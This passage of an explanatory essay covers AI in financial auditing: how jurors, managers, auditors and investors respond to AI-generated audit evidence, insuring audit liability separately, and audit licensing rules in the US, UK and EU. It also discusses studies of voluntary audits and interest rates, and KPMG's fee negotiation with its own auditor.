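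How the AI examined the records may also affect how jurors judge the auditor. *The effects of the internal control opinion and use of audit data* (Sanderson, 2022) compared software that analyses every transaction with traditional sampling. After an audit failure, jurors were harder on auditors who had sampled, at least if they had also approved the company's internal controls.

Jurors may trust a machine to be impartial and thorough but not to decide what deserves a closer look, which would explain all of these results. If so, a firm would do best in court if it let AI test everything and had people choose what to follow up, under a published standard. This is a guess from a handful of experiments with different cases. Most of them predate current models, and jurors who use AI every day may see it differently. Real lawsuits against auditors usually settle before a jury decides anything,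 though the lawyers who negotiate the settlement will have a jury in mind.

In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence in Auditing*, Libby and Witz suggest that AI could help firms build good relationships with clients while still appearing objective. But if jurors assume the AI is objective, a firm that gives it lenient instructions may be less likely to pay damages for doing so.

### Selling the liability separately

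If an audit combines checking and insurance, a company could buy the two from different sellers. An AI auditor would check the accounts for a few hundred dollars, and an insurer would pay the bank if the accounts were wrong. The bank might be better off, since it could collect without proving negligence.

*Financial Statements Insurance*, a proposal by economists that predates modern AI, would have companies buy policies that compensate investors for losses from misrepresented accounts. The insurer, instead of the audited company, would choose and pay the auditor. Because the insurer would have to pay for missed errors, it would want the auditor to find them. Companies would also publish their premiums, which, unlike a clean opinion, would show investors how risky the insurer thought the accounts were.

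An ordinary liability policy wouldn't be enough, because it would normally exclude deliberate misrepresentation by the insured company, and many of the worst misstatements are deliberate. Investors would need a policy that pays them even if the company that bought it had lied to the insurer.

The insurer would also have to set a premium. Trout and colleagues calculate it by adjusting the expected loss for the type of system, the industry and the danger of many losses at once, then dividing by one minus the profit margin. Suppose a bank loses $400,000 on average when misstated accounts get a clean opinion, and the insurer wants a 20% margin. For the AI auditor that catches 90% of misstated accounts, a clean opinion has about a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and the premium is about $2,600. For the auditor that catches 50%, the premium is about $12,800. If the insurer considers the two equally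 likely, it has to charge about $7,800.

At that price, companies with the better auditor pay three times what their risk justifies, and some will go without insurance. The remaining customers are then riskier on average, so the insurer has to raise its price again. The insurer has the same problem as the bank, which is that nobody knows the AI auditor's detection rate.

An insurer is better placed to find out how often an AI auditor misses errors. It can refuse cover until it has planted errors in test accounts and seen how many the auditor catches. It also learns about real misses from customers' claims, which it can combine across thousands of companies. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that insurers would become private regulators of AI, running their own audits and refusing to cover unsafe designs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to connect records of what an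 AI agent did with the losses an insurer has to estimate. Because claims arrive slowly and models change quickly, Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely more on repeated testing of the current system.

To set a price, the insurer would need to know more than the detection rate, including who supplied the documents, whether the company could change the AI's instructions, how often people overrode its findings and whether anyone had replaced the model since the last test.

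The insurer would also need to know how many of its customers depend on the same model. With 1,000 customers and a 0.5% risk each, it expects about five claims a year, costing about $2 million against premiums of $2.6 million. If the misses are unrelated, the number will usually stay close to five. But if a flaw in a shared model caused 100 claims in one year out of twenty, and there were none in the other nineteen, the average would still be five. The bad year would cost $40 million, about fifteen times that year's premiums. The insurer could insist on a mix of models or buy insurance of its own, but either would raise the price.

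So the objection is sound in principle, and it may threaten established audit firms more than a better AI model would. An insurer that risks its own money needs an accurate auditor that the insured company can't influence, not a famous name on the report, and it could run an AI auditor itself. The bank would still depend on an outsider with something to lose, but that outsider would be the insurer. Where the law requires a signed audit, the company would have to pay for that as well.

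## Audits the law requires and audits bought by choice

No law requires the shift-planning company to buy an audit, but it would pay for one because its bank asked for audited accounts. A company listed on a stock exchange has to buy an audit every year, even if none of its investors value it. If governments dropped that requirement, some listed companies might stop buying audits, but the bank could still ask the shift-planning company for audited accounts.

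The law also helps accounting firms by restricting who may sell an audit. A bank may lend based on an AI auditor's results, but in the United States only a licensed CPA firm may issue an audit opinion. Repealing the requirement to buy audits would therefore affect the firms differently from allowing unlicensed providers to sign them.

### Who has to buy an audit and who may sign it

In the United States, companies with publicly traded shares or bonds must have an audit, while private companies generally don't have to. A listed company's auditor must be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and the audit firm signs the report in its own name.

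EU law requires audits of medium-sized and large companies, and of listed companies, banks and insurers of any size. Member states can extend the duty to small companies. The EU's audit directive defines a statutory auditor as a natural person, and at least one such person has to sign the report. An AI system can't meet that definition however accurate it is. Approved auditors must also hold most of the voting rights in an audit firm, so an AI developer could hold only a minority of them.

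In the UK, a private company is normally exempt from a statutory audit if it stays within two of three limits: £15 million in sales, £7.5 million in assets and 50 employees. The sales limit was only £90,000 when the exemption began in 1994, and raising it has exempted more companies. With thirty employees, the shift-planning company would be exempt unless both its sales and its assets exceeded the limits.

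| What the company buys | Does the law require it? | Who may sign |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of a US-listed company | Yes | An accounting firm registered with the PCAOB |
| Audit of a large private company in the UK | Yes | A registered audit firm, through a named person |
| Audit of a private US company that wants a loan | Usually not | A CPA firm |
| SOC 2 report | No | A CPA firm |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Usually not | Any certification body, though a customer may insist on an accredited one |

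### Who answers for work done by AI

The PCAOB has no standard on AI and isn't writing one. Its agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists projects on subjects such as fraud, independence and companies at risk of failing, and some of these projects may take technology into account. Its staff are also researching new technology and plan guidance on how companies and their auditors use "super intelligence" (the agenda's term). The PCAOB's chairman, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job but will make accounting stronger (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

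AI currently falls under the PCAOB's general rules for technology. Auditors who use software to analyse electronic records must judge whether the information is relevant and reliable, and must investigate the items the software flags. According to CalCPA, firms assume these rules allow AI, although the PCAOB has never formally confirmed it.

Inspectors have already criticised some firms that used AI to find unusual journal entries, because the firms hadn't recorded how they set up the tool, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. Missing records like these count as a deficiency even if the AI was right. But one PCAOB board member has warned that inspectors could demand so much paperwork about a model that using it costs more than sampling by hand.

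QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard on audit firms' quality control, takes effect on 15 December 2026. According to Fieldguide, which sells AI audit software, the standard covers whether a firm's technology is reliable and secure enough for its audits. Since June, firms unsure how a standard applies have been able to ask the PCAOB's staff for informal views through a new consultation process (PCAOB, 2026).

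In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes its March guidance as the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI, and states that "the human auditor is always accountable". The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* adds that the firm and the partner in charge keep full responsibility for the quality of the audit.

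The guidance describes three ways AI can harm an audit. The AI's output may be wrong, staff may misread a correct output, or the firm's method may not meet auditing standards even when the output is correct and staff use it as intended. An accurate AI auditor is therefore not enough to make an audit lawful.

The FRC gives the example of an auditor who asks an AI tool to rate a company's controls one by one and then combine the ratings. If nobody asks the tool to look for weaknesses the controls share, the overall rating may be too favourable. For example, twenty controls may each look sound but all depend on the same administrator.

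The international standard-setter is revising the underlying rules more slowly. In August, IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) set out proposed changes to three core standards on evidence and on how auditors respond to risks, including a new definition of audit evidence for "today's digital environment". Comments close on 15 December, and IAASB's *Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027. The board also aims to finish in early 2028 its revision of the standard on confirmations from banks and other outsiders, the kind of evidence that failed at Wirecard.

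The IAASB plans only non-binding material on how firms should manage AI tools. It consulted more than 240 people on AI at eight meetings in 2025, according to its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026). In the United States, the AICPA's standards board, which writes the rules for private-company audits, is considering guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

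These bodies agree that people answer for the audit, but they haven't specified how much of the work people must do. The international standards require the partner to be sufficiently involved throughout but don't set a number of hours. A partner who worked 2,000 hours a year and signed 500 AI-run audits would have four hours for each. A firm built on AI can probably operate under today's rules if licensed people control it and sign its reports. Its main legal risk would be that an inspector might later decide four hours wasn't enough.

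### Garfield Law

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, which it called the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised to provide regulated legal services. Garfield helps small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Prices start at £2, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* (2025). Other law firms can offer the service under their own brands, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

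The SRA licensed the company, not the AI system. SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* names Philip Young, an experienced litigator who co-founded the firm, as head of both legal practice and finance. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The licence is much broader than the current service, since it also covers probate and appearing in court.

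The SRA limited what the system can do. Garfield takes a step only if the client approves it, and the system can't propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. Like any law firm, Garfield must also carry insurance. The SRA's minimum for a firm organised as a company is £3 million per claim, 300 times the largest debt Garfield pursues in the small claims court.

Garfield is still on the SRA's register, so it has kept its licence. The licence isn't evidence of how many of its claims succeed or how many clients complain, which would be better measures of how it has done.

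An audit regulator could copy much of this arrangement. It could license an AI-based firm to audit small private companies, name the people responsible and require insurance that covers the AI's mistakes. But it couldn't let the client approve each step, because the client would then control its own audit. A licensed auditor or the lender would have to approve the steps instead.

Mistakes are also easier to notice in debt collection than in auditing. Garfield's client soon finds out whether the debtor has paid, while a bank may never learn that an audit missed something. One AI error can also affect many audits at once, so insurance that is ample for a £10,000 debt could be far too small for an audit firm.

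### British companies that could stop

In 2004, the UK raised the sales limit for audit exemption from £1 million to £5.6 million, which let thousands of companies stop buying audits. Lennox and Pittman (2011) studied how companies responded in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*. Of 5,139 small private companies that had needed an audit the year before, 3,440 (67%) kept it in the first year and 1,699 dropped it, according to Lennox's article for Singapore's accountants, ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*.

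Researchers can't measure the value of an audit by comparing these two groups, because the companies that chose an audit may have been better borrowers to begin with. Economists call this problem selection. Lennox and Pittman therefore compared each company with itself a year earlier. A company that kept its audit had the same kind of checking in both years, but in 2004 outsiders could see for the first time that it had chosen to be checked.

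These companies' credit ratings rose, even after the researchers allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. Ratings fell for the companies that dropped their audits. This could be because they lost the checking, because outsiders wondered why they had stopped, or both.

A company's credit rating can rise when audits become voluntary, even if its audit stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of all companies will fail to pay their debts. While every company must have an audit, a lender can't use the audit to tell them apart and assumes a 10% risk for each. Now suppose audits become voluntary and two thirds of the companies keep theirs. If the risk is 7% among those companies and 16% among the rest, the lender can lower its estimate for a company that keeps its audit from 10% to 7%.

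The fees suggest that many of the companies that later dropped their audit had never wanted one. In 2003, those that later dropped it paid £4,270 on average, and those that kept it £5,680. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the company and of the audit firm. Lennox concludes that the companies that dropped the audit had spent as little as possible on it while the law required it.

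The 67% may overstate how many companies wanted an audit for its own sake. It covers only the first year, when some companies may have renewed out of habit or because an old loan agreement required it. Dedman, Kausar and Lennox found in *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* that companies were more likely to keep buying audits if they were riskier or wanted to raise capital, which suggests that much of the demand came from outside financiers.

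A better credit rating may also show only that rating agencies like audits, not that the company became more likely to pay. In Accountancy Age's *'Unaudited accounts risk credit rating and wider economy'* (2016), a manager at the credit agency Graydon warned that companies that dropped their audits would probably get less credit. Agencies like Graydon use companies' accounts, so they benefit when someone else pays to check them. But a company that needs credit from its suppliers has to care about its rating whether or not the agency is right.

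Cheap AI audits could weaken this signal. If an audit cost £100, many more companies would buy one, so having one would set a company apart less. A company with something to hide would have reason to refuse even a free audit, but only if it expected the auditor to find the problem.

### Interest rates with and without an audit

In his dissertation, *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (2010), which became a journal article in 2011, Minnis tried to estimate the financial benefit of audits. He studied private American companies, using accounts from 2001 to 2008 that accounting firms and banks had entered into a commercial database. His main analysis covered 26,005 yearly records. Roughly a quarter of the companies had audits, and most of the others had paid an accountant for a more limited service.

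The audited companies paid interest rates 0.64 percentage points lower on average. *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Cassar, 2011) gives the gap in a later version as 0.69 points, which saves a company $6,900 a year for every $1 million it borrows. If an audit costs $20,000 and has no other benefit, it pays for itself only when the company owes more than about $2.9 million. If AI cut the price to $5,000 and lenders offered the same discount, the break-even debt would be about $725,000. Cheaper audits could therefore lead many companies that now go without an audit to buy one.

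Minnis had no change in the law to help him deal with selection, so he used an instrument, which is something that makes companies more likely to have an audit but doesn't affect their interest rates in any other way. He chose the share of companies in each state that had audits, reasoning that state licensing and tax rules affect how easy an audit is to get and how useful it is. He used this share to estimate each company's choice, then corrected the interest rates for hidden differences between companies that did and didn't choose an audit. He got similar results when he matched audited companies with unaudited ones that looked similar in the data.

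Cassar doubted that the instrument worked. The share of audited companies ranged from 8.1% to 38.5% across states, which seems too wide a gap for licensing rules to explain. The gap might instead reflect local wealth, industries or banks, all of which could affect interest rates directly.

The data also didn't show whether a loan had collateral or a fixed rate. In a Federal Reserve survey of small businesses, Cassar found that interest rates were 1.45 percentage points higher on fixed-rate loans than on floating-rate ones, about twice the gap that Minnis attributed to audits. After Cassar controlled for company size, audits had no significant link to interest rates in the survey.

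An audit could appear to lower a company's interest rate without changing what it pays. Minnis had to estimate each rate by dividing a company's yearly interest by its debt. If a company reports $70,000 of interest and $1 million of debt, its estimated rate is 7%. If an auditor then finds another $100,000 of debt that carries no interest, the estimate falls to 6.4%. That drop alone would be as large as the gap Minnis found, although few audits probably find that much missing debt.

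Other studies disagree too. Cassar cites a study of 1,481 private American companies that found no link between audits and interest rates. A Korean study found that audited companies paid lower rates. It also looked at 840 companies that had started or stopped having audits, and those that started paid significantly lower rates afterwards. Comparing a company with itself removes lasting differences, such as an honest owner, but a company may hire its first auditor just when its business is improving, which could also lower its rate. A saving of between zero and about 0.7 percentage points seems plausible.

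Minnis has better evidence that audits give lenders more useful accounts. Profits in audited accounts predicted the next year's cash flow better than profits in unaudited ones. The difference came largely from accruals, which are income or costs that a company records before or after the money moves, as with the software company's two-year subscriptions. Auditors have most to correct in accruals, which suggests that the audits helped, though better-run companies may simply keep better books. AI agents also have trouble with accruals. In FinancialAuditBench, the models did worst on revenue and unpaid customer bills, so lenders may have good reason to give a smaller discount for an AI audit.

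### Banks that ask less in good times

Lenders' own demand for audits rises and falls. *Economic Growth and Financial Statement Verification* (Lisowsky, Minnis and Sutherland, 2019) uses accounts that banks collected from borrowers before, during and after the American housing boom. During the boom, banks cut back on collecting audited accounts from construction companies nearly twice as fast as from companies in other industries. The banks asked for more again after the boom.

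Comparing industries helps reduce selection bias, because a housing boom changes how eager banks are to lend to all builders, regardless of each builder's quality. Banks that had collected more audited accounts during the boom lost less on their loans afterwards. The audits may not be the reason, since a bank that stopped asking for them had probably become careless in other ways.

If banks compete for borrowers by asking for less paperwork, voluntary demand for audits will be weakest just when bad loans are building up. A legal requirement still applies even when lenders ask for less, which may be one of the better reasons for having one.

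### What would happen if the rules changed

Critics think licensing mainly protects established firms. A third of the British companies dropped their audits as soon as they could, and most of the American companies in Minnis's data never bought one. In the Delve case, licensed firms signed hundreds of nearly identical SOC 2 reports, and some customers filed them unread. Accountants also have a lot of influence over the rules.

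This view fits a company whose owner runs it and borrows little, because hardly any outsiders rely on its accounts. It also fits customers who want a SOC 2 report only to complete a file. Both would probably buy the cheapest option the rules allowed, or nothing.

Others expect demand to survive because lenders and customers also ask for audits. Cassar reports that lenders can require an audit for large loans secured by customers' unpaid bills, that some kinds of insurance depend on one, and that builders often need one to get a surety bond, which pays if they don't finish a job. No law requires these audits, but a company that wants the loan, insurance or bond may have to buy one. This view also fits the bank in the running example and a retail chain that cares about protecting its employees' bank details.

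Listed companies would probably buy audits even if the law didn't require them, though today's data can't show this because they all have to buy them. Before federal law required audits in the 1930s, most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had them. The economist George Benston put the share at 82% in 1926.

Some people, such as a small supplier owed £3,000 or an employee worried about a pension, would like a company to be audited but have no power to insist on it. A legal requirement gives them the audit they already want. Lennox compares audits to street lighting, which also benefits people who don't pay for it, so a free market may provide too little of either.

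The studies of voluntary audits don't settle the argument about licensing, however, because they tested only the legal requirement to buy an audit. Every British company that kept its audit still had to use a licensed firm. The 67% figure is evidence that companies and their lenders wanted audits, but it doesn't show that they would have rejected a cheaper one from an unlicensed AI company.

ISO certification is the closest thing to an unlicensed audit market, since anyone can set up a certification body. Many certifiers still pay for optional accreditation, which suggests that buyers who can't judge a certifier want someone else to check it. If the law let unlicensed AI companies sign audits, banks would probably ask for a similar check, or for an insurer willing to cover the AI's mistakes.

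Critics argue that established audit firms keep their customers mainly because of licensing. An AI-based firm can test this under current law by hiring licensed partners to sign its audits and charging much less than its competitors. If the critics are right, it should quickly take many customers from the established firms. If customers stay and keep paying more, they must be getting something else from those firms, or at least think they are.

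## How managers and investors respond to AI auditors

An established firm's audit may also be valuable because people act on its findings. Suppose an accurate AI auditor reports that the software company has recorded too much revenue. The report helps the bank only if the partner at the audit firm takes it seriously and the company's managers correct the accounts. An audit can also help without finding anything, if managers keep honest books because they expect it to catch any cheating. Experiments have tested both effects, mostly with imaginary companies.

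### Managers who face a correction

In *How Do Financial Executives Respond to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie (2021) asked 115 finance executives to act for a fictional company that had valued a patent more highly than its auditor did. The case randomly varied whether the auditor's estimate came from a person or from the audit firm's own AI system, and whether the company used human specialists or AI for its own valuations. The executives rated how reasonable the auditor's figure was and then decided how far to move towards it.

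*Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) found that when the company used human specialists, executives considered the figure from an auditor's AI about as reasonable as a human auditor's. When the company used AI itself, they preferred the auditor's AI and moved nearly 20% closer to its figure than to a human auditor's, a difference of $1,045,391. Managers usually want to keep such values high, so they were accepting an unwelcome correction.

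In Goizueta Business School's *The Use of AI in Financial Reporting*, Estep explains that a company's own use of AI signals that the method is acceptable, which made the auditor's figure seem more accurate. The executives read about the company's AI use in a case description, and the researchers assigned them to groups at random, so their own experience with AI doesn't explain the result. The Wisconsin School of Business concludes that an auditor whose client uses AI may run a bigger risk by not using it, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from a case about one hypothetical patent.

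In *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, Godewatta, Phang and colleagues (2025) told 100 finance executives that an auditor wanted to cut the value of a company's patents by $8 million. Half the executives had expected a cut of $7–9 million. The others had expected only $3–5 million, so the auditor's figure was a surprise to them. The figure came from either an AI system or the audit firm's valuation specialists. Before negotiating, the executives chose a first offer, a goal and the largest cut they would accept.

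| Average cut, in $ million | Expected, from AI | Expected, from specialists | Surprising, from AI | Surprising, from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | 4.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Goal | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Largest acceptable cut | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

The executives conceded more to the AI when they had expected its answer than when they hadn't. When a figure surprised them, they rated its credibility 6.0 out of 10 if it came from the AI and 7.8 if it came from the specialists. One wrote that "AI valuation is not a proven method". When they had expected the figure, they rated the two sources about the same.

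The finding about surprises is the weaker of the two. Only the difference in the largest acceptable cut was statistically significant at the 5% level. The executives also offered the specialists more after a surprise than without one, which is hard to explain and could be chance in groups of about 25 people. Afterwards, 27 of the 100 couldn't correctly say whether the figure had come from AI, although leaving them out gave similar results.

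If the pattern is real, it weakens the case for AI auditors. Managers need little persuading to make a correction they already expect. An audit adds most when it finds something they didn't expect or hoped nobody would notice, and in this experiment the AI's findings had less influence in those cases.

### Auditors who discount their own firm's AI

A finding may not reach the client if the auditors don't believe it. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, studied auditors at the four largest firms who were about to propose a correction. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes the case. A bank had set aside too little for bad loans, and the audit firm's evidence suggested that this overstated the bank's profit by $28 million. The evidence was identical except that it came from either the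 firm's human specialists or its AI system.

The researchers also varied how the bank had made its estimate. In one version, loan officers used their own judgment. In the other, the bank applied market data by a uniform method. This method looked more objective but left as much room for bias, and the bank had picked the two most favourable of three property price indices.

When the client's estimate came from the uniform method, the 170 auditors in the final sample proposed an average correction of $19.8 million if the evidence came from specialists and $11.2 million if it came from AI. When the estimate came from the loan officers' judgment, the averages were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, a difference that could be due to chance. The auditors therefore discounted the AI mainly when the client's figure looked rigorous. Managers who wanted to hide a loss could exploit this by presenting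 a biased estimate in a tidy spreadsheet.

The 170 exclude 29 people who misremembered key facts of the case. When they were included, it was no longer clear that the AI's disadvantage depended on the bank's method. Only 4% of the auditors had ever worked with AI on an audit, so most were reacting to something unfamiliar.

Auditors seem to discount AI advice less when it comes with a detailed explanation. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers a similar case about an understated reserve for insurance claims. When the specialist's memo only outlined the method and assumptions, the managers proposed smaller corrections if it came from AI than if it came from a human. The gap disappeared when the memo explained the method and assumptions in detail.

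The human specialists' advantage over the AI disappeared partly because the managers trusted the AI more, but also because they trusted the specialists less. Some of that advantage had existed because the managers deferred to experts whose reasoning nobody had examined. An audit firm could therefore make its auditors more sceptical of human specialists and less dismissive of AI by requiring both to explain their reasoning.

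However, auditors sometimes prefer a system that is harder to inspect. *Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (Gies College of Business, 2025) describes a study in which Ulla and Commerford compared algorithms that learn from new data with fixed ones. When an estimate was very uncertain, auditors relied more on the learning algorithm, although its workings were less transparent.

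Professional pride may also affect how auditors respond to AI. In an experiment described by Gies College of Business (2026), some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest before they considered advice based partly on AI. The researchers suggest in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that experienced auditors may discount such advice to cope with the fear that their expertise is becoming obsolete. If so, they could resist a more accurate model more strongly, because it would be a greater threat.

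If the audit partner gives an AI auditor's finding half the weight of a colleague's, the client has less to argue against. This is true even if the AI resists pressure from the client, as the better models did in Wang's tests.

### Investors and AI forecasts

Investors rely on audited accounts but seldom see how the auditor worked. Experiments on their trust in AI have mostly used forecasts rather than audits. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) ran four experiments with 3,600 Americans with investing experience. In the largest, 1,800 people first estimated the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They then read a forecast of 5% and could change their estimate. The five people whose estimates came closest to the actual return would each win €50.

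The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) reports how people responded to a forecast from Goldman Sachs analysts, Goldman Sachs analysts using AI, or an AI model alone. On average, people moved about half the distance towards the forecast, so someone who had expected 9% would go down to about 7%. They moved significantly less when the analysts had used AI. They found the analysts alone most credible, the analysts using AI less credible, and the AI model least credible. The paper calls this ranking somewhat surprising given recent advances in AI.

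In follow-up experiments, people rated the AI's forecast only slightly less credible than the analysts', by less than 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. People who knew more about AI responded more strongly to forecasts made with its help. In another experiment, 600 people learned which statistical method an AI model had used. They followed the forecast more closely if the model used ordinary least squares, a basic technique that usually predicts returns worse than newer ones. They may have preferred it because it was familiar or sounded simpler. In a further experiment, people tended to follow a forecast attributed to ChatGPT less closely than the analysts' forecast, despite the familiar name.

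*Valuing Algorithms Over Experts* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2024) found that participants were willing to pay more for an algorithm's stock price forecasts than for those of financial experts. The two studies measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Someone may be willing to buy an algorithm's forecast and still be slow to change their mind when it disagrees with them.

### Distrust of AI and distrust of a source nobody answers for

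When the investor experiment replaced "the analysts of Goldman Sachs" with "an advanced AI model", it removed both the human analysts and a well-known bank whose reputation would suffer from a bad forecast. Investors who found the AI less credible may have doubted the technology, or may have wanted a named firm behind the forecast.

When people read that Goldman Sachs analysts had used AI, they moved less towards the forecast, even though the bank still stood behind it. At least some of the distrust therefore seems to concern AI itself. The experiments with auditors suggest the same. In the bad-loans case, the audit firm approved both the AI and the specialists, and the auditors agreed about equally that their firm saw each as credible (5.6 out of 7 for the AI and 5.9 for the specialists). They still gave the AI's evidence less weight than the specialists'.

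Even these experiments don't completely separate the two kinds of distrust. A human specialist can defend an estimate in a meeting and, unlike an AI system, may lose a job over a bad one. The auditors may have discounted the AI because no particular person's reputation depended on its answer.

Finance executives' views on AI also suggest that accountability matters. In the survey that accompanied the patent experiment, they welcomed AI but insisted that people should make the decisions and take responsibility for them. Monash Business School's *Trust versus technology* (2026) reports that managers' resistance to surprising corrections fell significantly when the auditor described AI as a tool that "supports human judgment and improves audit quality". But that description implies both that a person remains responsible and that the audit will be better, so it isn't clear which idea reduced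 the resistance.

All the audit experiments described here assume that an audit firm backs the AI, so they don't show how people would treat an AI auditor without one. A more useful experiment would give loan officers the same company report and vary two facts independently: whether AI or people checked it, and whether a licensed firm signed it and accepted liability. If the officers ignored unsigned reports and trusted signed ones equally whether AI or people had checked them, a new AI-based firm would mainly need a credible signature. If they trusted signed reports less when AI had checked them, the firm would also have to overcome distrust of the technology.

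### Lying to a machine

Audits also change behaviour by making people afraid of getting caught. *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (2025) tested this with 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany. It adapted a well-known experiment in which people privately roll a die and report the result. Each student instead drew a numbered card and reported the number on a computer. One student in each session would win €15 times the number they reported, so reporting a six was worth €90. The researchers had secretly put a 2 on 95 of the 100 cards, which let them identify almost every lie.

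The winner's report could then be checked. Higher numbers were more likely to trigger a check, and bigger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. A student who drew a 2 and claimed a 6 had a 40% chance of a penalty, which would cut the prize to €15. The lie was still worth €60 on average, compared with €30 for the truth, so a student who cared only about money should have lied.

A person or a computer program carried out the check, following the same rules. Half of the groups knew the rules and the odds. The others knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the prize.

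| Who checked, and what students knew | Students | Share who lied | Average number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, known rules | 48 | 48% | 3.1 |
| Machine, known rules | 41 | 49% | 3.2 |
| Person, secret rules | 43 | 40% | 3.2 |
| Machine, secret rules | 38 | 58% | 4.2 |

When students knew the rules for checking, it made almost no difference whether a person or the machine checked. When the rules were secret, the difference in how many students lied could be chance, but those who lied exaggerated significantly more to the machine than to the person. Of the 22 who lied to the machine, 18 claimed a six. Keeping the machine's rules secret had an even bigger effect, raising the average exaggeration among liars by about 1.3.

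The students who lied did so as much as they could, probably because the secret rules gave them no way to weigh a small lie against a big one. That should also apply with a human checker, but the effect was weaker there. The study suggests that people may care less about being judged by a machine. It cites earlier work in which people were more willing to misreport their taxes to software than to a human professional, because they had less of a sense that somebody was present.

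The machine in this experiment followed fixed rules and wasn't AI, and a person still looked at the card. The groups were small, and even students who got caught still received money. A finance chief who could lose a job or go to prison has more to fear, whether a person or a machine does the checking.

Still, the result suggests a simple precaution for AI audits. An audit firm could publish how often its AI checks large or unusual entries and what happens when it finds a false one, without revealing which entries it will check. The students who knew the rules didn't know whether the machine would check their own card. The pollution inspections in Gujarat also kept the timing of repeat measurements secret, which an audit firm could do while still publishing the odds and penalties.

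### What audit clients say, and whether distrust is fading

Audit clients are divided about AI. The Financial Education & Research Foundation, the research arm of an association of finance executives, surveyed 95 finance and accounting professionals between September 2025 and January 2026. Half said that AI had improved the quality of their latest audit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026). The survey came out in April 2026 but covered audits of 2024 accounts, so the answers describe older tools. With so few respondents, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

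FERF's *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving* suggests that AI hadn't necessarily failed for the other half. Some said their auditors worked faster but offered no more insight and didn't challenge them more. Clients are also poor judges of audit quality, since they can't see the misstatements an audit missed.

Journal of Accountancy's *AI and the audit* reports a much more favourable response in a survey of 210 finance leaders by the accounting firm BDO, where 97% said they would pay more for an audit firm that uses advanced technology. But BDO sells audits, so it has an interest in that answer, and respondents could say yes without actually having to pay more.

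Several of the experiments are old by AI standards. The bad-loans study dates from 2019, the patent study from 2021 and the study of detailed explanations from April 2022, all before the release of ChatGPT. The die-roll experiment took place in December 2023 and the investor experiments in August and September 2024. Even the Monash paper, from June 2025, predates the models that audit firms can buy now. But most participants read a description of an AI system rather than using one, so the results depend more on what people believed about the models than on how good the models were.

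Those beliefs have probably changed. Few auditors had worked with AI in 2019, but all four of the largest firms now use AI agents. The patent study suggests that managers accept an auditor's AI more readily when their own company uses AI. In the investor experiments, people who knew more about AI responded more to AI-assisted forecasts. Both results suggest that distrust could fade as AI spreads, although ChatGPT's well-known name didn't persuade investors.

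Managers in the early patent study were quite willing to follow an auditor's AI, while those in the later Monash study were reluctant when the answer surprised them. But the studies used different cases and people, so they can't show whether managers are becoming more or less willing to follow AI. The simplest test would be to repeat the bad-loans experiment with auditors who now use AI every week. Regular use might close the gap for routine findings, but managers may keep blaming the AI for findings they don't like.

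## Which services buyers keep buying from established firms, and at what price

Real fee negotiations are better evidence of how much people value an established audit firm than experiments with imaginary companies, which are only suggestive. In 2025 KPMG, which also sells audits, told its own auditor that AI should make the work cheaper.

Grant Thornton UK audits KPMG International, the British umbrella organisation that coordinates KPMG's national firms. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*, KPMG asked Grant Thornton to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor if it didn't cut the fee significantly. KPMG paid $357,000 for the 2025 audit, down 14% from $416,000 for 2024. Michaela Peisger, who led the talks for KPMG, had long been an audit partner, so she knew far more about audit costs than most finance chiefs do.

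Besides AI, KPMG argued that its books weren't especially complicated and that Grant Thornton, after several years, knew the business well enough to work faster. Either argument could justify a lower fee without AI, and the threat to leave could also have lowered it. FERF reports that at least one company in its survey got 25–30% off by inviting competing offers, and then stayed with its auditor. The exchange rate also affects the 14%, because KPMG would have paid in pounds.

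Grant Thornton wouldn't discuss the talks, but said its fees reflect the cost of its people and technology and may change as those costs do. KPMG made roughly the argument an audit firm would make to a client asking for a discount, saying that AI can make audits more efficient but also costs money to develop and run, and that its main effect would probably be better audits.

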